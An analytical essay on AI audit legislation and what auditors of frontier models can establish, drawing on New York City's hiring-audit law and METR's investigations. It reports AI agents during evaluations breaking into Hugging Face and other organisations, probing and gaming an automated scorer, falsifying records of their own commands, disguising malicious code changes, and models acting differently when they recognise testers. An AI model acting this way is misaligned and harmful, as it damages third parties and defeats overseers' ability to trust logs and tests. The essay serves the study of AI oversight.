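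Other legislators doubt that private auditors should decide what is safe. Senator Maria Cantwell wants a federal standards agency to write the safeguards and independent auditors to confirm, before a release, that developers meet them, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Officials would decide in advance which safeguards are adequate, and auditors would only check compliance. This would stop Developer A from choosing its own threshold, but the agency would have to write good standards and keep them current, which Europe's standards bodies have found very hard.

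Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to check models as well. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before release. His concern about clearances is reasonable, since an auditor who can't see intelligence about an enemy's weapons programme may misjudge whether a model would help that programme. But a review before release would give little evidence of how the company behaves afterwards, and his bill would let a developer release the model if the government missed its deadline.

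### Do these laws create a new checklist?

The fixed lists in the audit laws mostly cover the audit itself. Illinois requires the auditor to sign the report and disclose any conflicts of interest, and neither requirement will go out of date when models change. The law doesn't name any benchmarks or safeguards.

The larger danger is that developers will write frameworks that are easy to pass. If staff have a 95 per cent chance of keeping each specific promise for a year, and failures are independent, a framework with 10 such promises has about a 60 per cent chance of no breaches that year (0.95^10), while one with 30 has about a 21 per cent chance. The company with 30 promises may be much more careful, but its auditor will usually have more deviations to explain. Illinois softens this by asking whether the developer *substantially* complied. A company that wants a spotless report will still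 do better with a few vague promises than many precise ones, and auditing will then have made its framework less useful.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that the FRONTIER Act stays flexible because it licenses organisations to judge adequacy and doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. This is largely right about the statute, but there would still be detailed requirements outside it. The Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Each verification organisation would have an approved plan listing its benchmarks and methods, and could lose its licence for departing from the plan in a way that materially harmed its work.

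An assessor who finds halfway through the year that a benchmark is saturated would risk using obsolete methods if she kept it and departing from her approved plan if she dropped it. The bill leaves it to regulations to decide how she can change the plan after approval. If a change takes a fortnight, her list of tests will be far more adaptable than one written into a statute, but if each change needs a long official review, the plan will in effect be a fixed checklist.

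The bill's compute threshold will clearly work less well over time, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. The bill requires her to consider improvements in training efficiency, which would often be a reason to lower the threshold. If capable models could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass a new act to cover them.

Some additional fixed rules would help. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer 2026) argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An assessor who arrives six months after a release can ask why managers rejected a safeguard, but if nobody wrote down the reasons, she will hear whatever account now suits the company. A rule that developers must record who approved each release, on what evidence and over whose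 objections would be prescriptive, but it would stay useful for any kind of model and make it harder to deceive auditors in both kinds of audit.

Illinois could also go some way towards checking whether developers' thresholds are adequate without introducing licensing. It could require the auditor to compare a developer's thresholds with those of its competitors and to publish the developer's reasons for any that are much looser. The auditor wouldn't have to decide how much risk was acceptable, but Developer A would have to explain publicly why it waits for 250 correct answers before acting when Developer B acts at 60.

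## What audits have found, and what they cannot yet establish

The first compulsory audits under Illinois's law are more than a year away, but there is already evidence from an older law on AI audits, New York City's Local Law 144. That law, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems.

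### New York City's hiring law

An employer that uses this kind of software has to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor works out how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and then compares the groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If the software puts forward 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer whose software has a ratio of 0.7 complies if it publishes the result and tells applicants that it uses the software.

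In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for these documents on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' finds and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit. (Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently.)

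Nobody outside the companies can tell whether most employers were breaking the law. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors such as a manager's opinion. So two companies can use the same product and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York.

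The number of employers that the law covers is unknown. If 20 of the 391 used covered software, 18 audits would mean that 90 per cent complied, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9 per cent. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing audit proves neither that an employer broke the law nor that it obeyed.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues (2024), in a companion study, that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that threshold. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

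An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to publish it. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, while the city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The researchers couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad audits, but they found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. That employer didn't reply when they asked about it.

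### Seventeen problems, of which the city found one

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

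The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't easily complain about a missing audit, because they can't know whether the employer needed one.

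The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a way of finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 findings.

This is some evidence on Schuett and colleagues' assumption that officials are better at judging a frontier AI company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The city's staff had the audits and apparently missed nearly all the problems, but the Comptroller's staff, who were also officials, found them. The department hadn't used its own formal procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, so its failure looks more like a lack of effort and expertise than proof that officials can't do the job.

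Frontier developers will find it harder to opt out of an audit law than New York City's employers did. There are only a few frontier developers, their revenue is fairly easy to establish, and the Illinois Attorney General will notice if a well-known AI company files nothing, whereas New York City keeps no central collection of audits. An auditor of a frontier developer also works with the company that trained the model. Most New York City employers rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can examine how the supplier built it.

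The lesson about discretion still applies inside the company. A frontier developer is the first to decide whether an event was a critical safety incident or whether a change to its framework was material, so an outsider who sees no report can't tell whether there was nothing to report. Developers will also fear lawsuits, as employers do.

The hiring audits were also much simpler. An impact ratio is one number divided by another, so two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. Even so, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Auditors of frontier AI will have to settle all of this for questions that have no agreed formula.

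### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The most detailed outside investigation of a frontier developer so far came after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software through a specified weakness. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose website developers use to share models and data. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine what the agents had done.

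METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. The agents with impossible tasks had started looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

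OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Locking up the answers wouldn't have done much to prevent the attack, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

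METR also learned that some of its evidence was false. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, about 7 per cent, agents tampered with the record of their own commands. The cases it found were small trials and easy to spot, and they seemed intended to deceive the scorer rather than people. But auditors of AI agents now have to consider that an agent may have altered the logs, even if everyone at the company is honest.

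#### Six days on site

OpenAI planned for METR to spend two days at its offices, then invited the team back twice. METR published its report on 26 August, four weeks after the two organizations agreed on the terms.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 by the end | Nothing with confidence, since it was unsure how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts |
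| 5–6 August | The same 285 | What kinds of message the agents sent, and that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A fairly complete sequence of events, and that agents had falsified some records |

To find out how much was missing, METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts of the agents that wrote them. With the final set of transcripts, it found the exact action behind 93 messages and identified the likely agent for six more. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the messages. That is slightly stronger than this check alone supports, because one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95 per cent. Because the transcripts had gaps, they captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

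A check of this kind partly solves the problem of proving that nothing is missing. This one worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An auditor looking for a secret training run may have no second record to compare with the first.

OpenAI was not required to extend METR's visit beyond the original two days. If it had not done so, the public account would have been based on roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

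#### Reading the evidence with OpenAI's model

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The computing alone cost about as much as a whole audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, which was too much to read themselves. They had the model search the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour and summarise what it found, then spot-checked the results.

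GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant for METR's analysis because around 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR found that the model often accepted the attacking agents' view of their own behaviour without question. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine maintenance, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR caught other errors late, such as a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but said it couldn't rule this out.

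METR also ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, but had no time to read much of the output from three of them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo said that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and he thinks auditors mainly need access to people. METR's experience partly supports this. Interviews with nine OpenAI researchers helped METR understand the data, but it needed the extra thousand transcripts to discover the falsified records.

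#### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, and the two agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether the test had contributed. METR was not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, or whether the company's investigation and repairs were adequate. It also couldn't examine similar message boards that agents had used in training since May.

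OpenAI covered some of these subjects in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. According to the report, the company investigated why its safeguards had failed and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR didn't see the report before it came out and didn't check its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state whether the removals mattered. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. It also admitted that knowing a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

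A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a law giving investigators, after serious incidents, the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. METR's admission is a good argument for such a law, because investigators wouldn't need to worry about being invited back if developers couldn't refuse them.

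### When a reviewer rejects the developer's argument

METR has also reviewed developers' claims before anything went wrong. A section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to check this argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

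METR did not claim that the risk was high. A developer can be right that its model is safe and still offer poor evidence for it. Rejecting the argument is a more modest conclusion than rating the risk, and a reviewer can defend it without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

The disagreement had some effect. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, the second of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR promised a further update if the final changes materially affected its opinion. Readers can therefore compare METR's two verdicts, which they can't do when a developer settles an auditor's objections in private.

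METR had a better opinion of Anthropic's separate report on the risk that the same model would secretly work against the company. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which drew on an unredacted copy, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places. The contrast is weak evidence that METR judges each argument on its merits, despite depending on Anthropic for access.

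Illinois will require auditors to assess only whether staff kept their promises. Both reviews assessed more than that, but they covered only the reports that Anthropic chose to submit. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it faithful to its public mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the next risk report, in August 2026. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so, and said it should request a review of at least the following report.

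A review of one company's report also can't show whether rival companies have the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to showing this by assessing, in a pilot, the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The Decoder reports that the assessment documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved. If each company had commissioned its own review, a reader might have blamed such incidents on one firm's carelessness.

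### Models that recognise the tester

An auditor who tests a new model has to predict how it will behave when other people use it, whereas someone investigating an incident has to work out what a model has already done. The auditor's prediction fails if the model behaves differently during the test than in use.

In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, reported that frontier models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to. Its researchers gave the models the same tasks and changed only the user's identity. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company.

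A small average effect can still change the result of an audit. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that answers more than 60 of 300 questions on pathogens. If a model would answer 62 for an ordinary user but only 59 for someone it recognises as a tester, the developer would not have to add the safeguards. An average can also hide a large change on a few tasks. If a model behaved normally on 98 of 100 tasks and completely differently on the other two, the average shift would look trivial, but those two tasks might be the dangerous ones.

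The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this recognition is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. An auditor who can read a model's reasoning therefore can't rely on it to show whether the model has recognised her.

Chiodo proposes observing models when they don't appear to detect a test, for example by sampling ordinary use. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. A sample of real conversations shows how a model treats its current users, but few of those users will be trying to build a weapon, and auditors want to know how the model would respond to one who was. They could make their tests look more like ordinary use, but they would then need a way to check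 that the model hadn't recognized them as tests.

### Abilities beyond the end of the scale

METR's measure of AI progress has a different problem. Its tasks are too short for the best models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR needs tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails.

In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure longer time horizons, so the true value could be 20 hours or 100.

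Adding a few longer tasks wouldn't help much. If a set included five tasks that take a person a week, a model with a true success rate of only 55 per cent would complete all five about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). METR would need many more such tasks to narrow its estimate. They are expensive, because somebody has to build each one and skilled people have to work on it for days to establish how long it takes.

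An auditor can still reach useful conclusions from a test like this. If a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can do eight hours of skilled work, the auditor can confirm that a model with a time horizon of at least 16 hours has passed the threshold. If the threshold were 40 hours, she couldn't tell whether the model had passed it. Auditors are therefore least able to rule out a dangerous ability in the most capable models, even when the model doesn't try to hide it.

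Harder tests would be able to measure stronger models for a while, though the best models may soon saturate those too. Auditors could also study how models fail, or run trials in which people use the model for real work. Neither method gives a single number to compare with a threshold, so auditors would have to rely more on their own judgement.

### Tests that harmed other people

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. The Hugging Face attack began in a routine evaluation, and OpenAI wasn't the only developer to lose control of a test. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that two named Claude models and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

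A more realistic hacking test is more informative but also more dangerous. A model cut off from the internet can't attack a stranger's computer, but testers also can't see how it would behave with the tools that customers give it. Testers who provide those tools must ensure that every target is part of the test, because a mistake in the settings can turn it into a crime against someone who never agreed to take part.

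Anthropic responded by pausing external cyber evaluations, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was a sensible precaution, but it also interrupted outside scrutiny of the abilities that had just caused harm. A developer that wanted less scrutiny could cite the same danger, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the pause was necessary.

Audit laws could deal with this by setting conditions for testing as well as for auditors. A tester might have to show that the test environment is sealed, watch the agents while they run and be able to stop them immediately. Somebody would also have to be responsible for warning victims. These rules could be fairly detailed because they concern how people run a test, not which test they choose. If a developer suspended outside testing, the law could require it to give the regulator its reasons and a date for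 resuming.

### Which conclusions an auditor can defend

Auditors can report most reliably on past events that left records. They can identify which steps of a release procedure staff skipped, and they can reconstruct an incident, as METR did, if they get enough data to check that little is missing.

| Claim | Can an auditor support it now? |
|---|---|
| Staff followed the company's release procedure for this model | Yes, if she can see the records and talk to staff |
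| These agents attacked that company, in this order | Mostly, if she has nearly complete records and enough time |
| The developer's evidence supports its conclusion about a risk | Yes, as an expert opinion that others can dispute |
| The model has at least this much ability | Yes, because she can demonstrate it |
| The model lacks a particular dangerous ability | Only weakly, since better methods might bring it out |
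| The model is safe | No |

The last claim would be hard to establish even if models never recognised a tester. Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 harmful requests, chosen to represent what real attackers would send, and it refuses them all. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Here that is 3 in 10,000, so if attackers sent a million such requests, the model could comply with about 300.

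More tests would lower that limit, but only for the kinds of request in the sample. New kinds appear as attackers invent methods and developers connect models to new tools. To show that a catastrophe is unlikely when one successful attack could cause it, an auditor would have to run an enormous number of tests and know that they covered every route an attacker might take.

An auditor can report that a model refused all 10,000 test requests, which safeguards were on, and what she didn't test. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on what the public gains from the model and who would suffer if it failed. An auditor has no special authority to decide that, and if the law doesn't give the decision to anyone else, the developer will make it.
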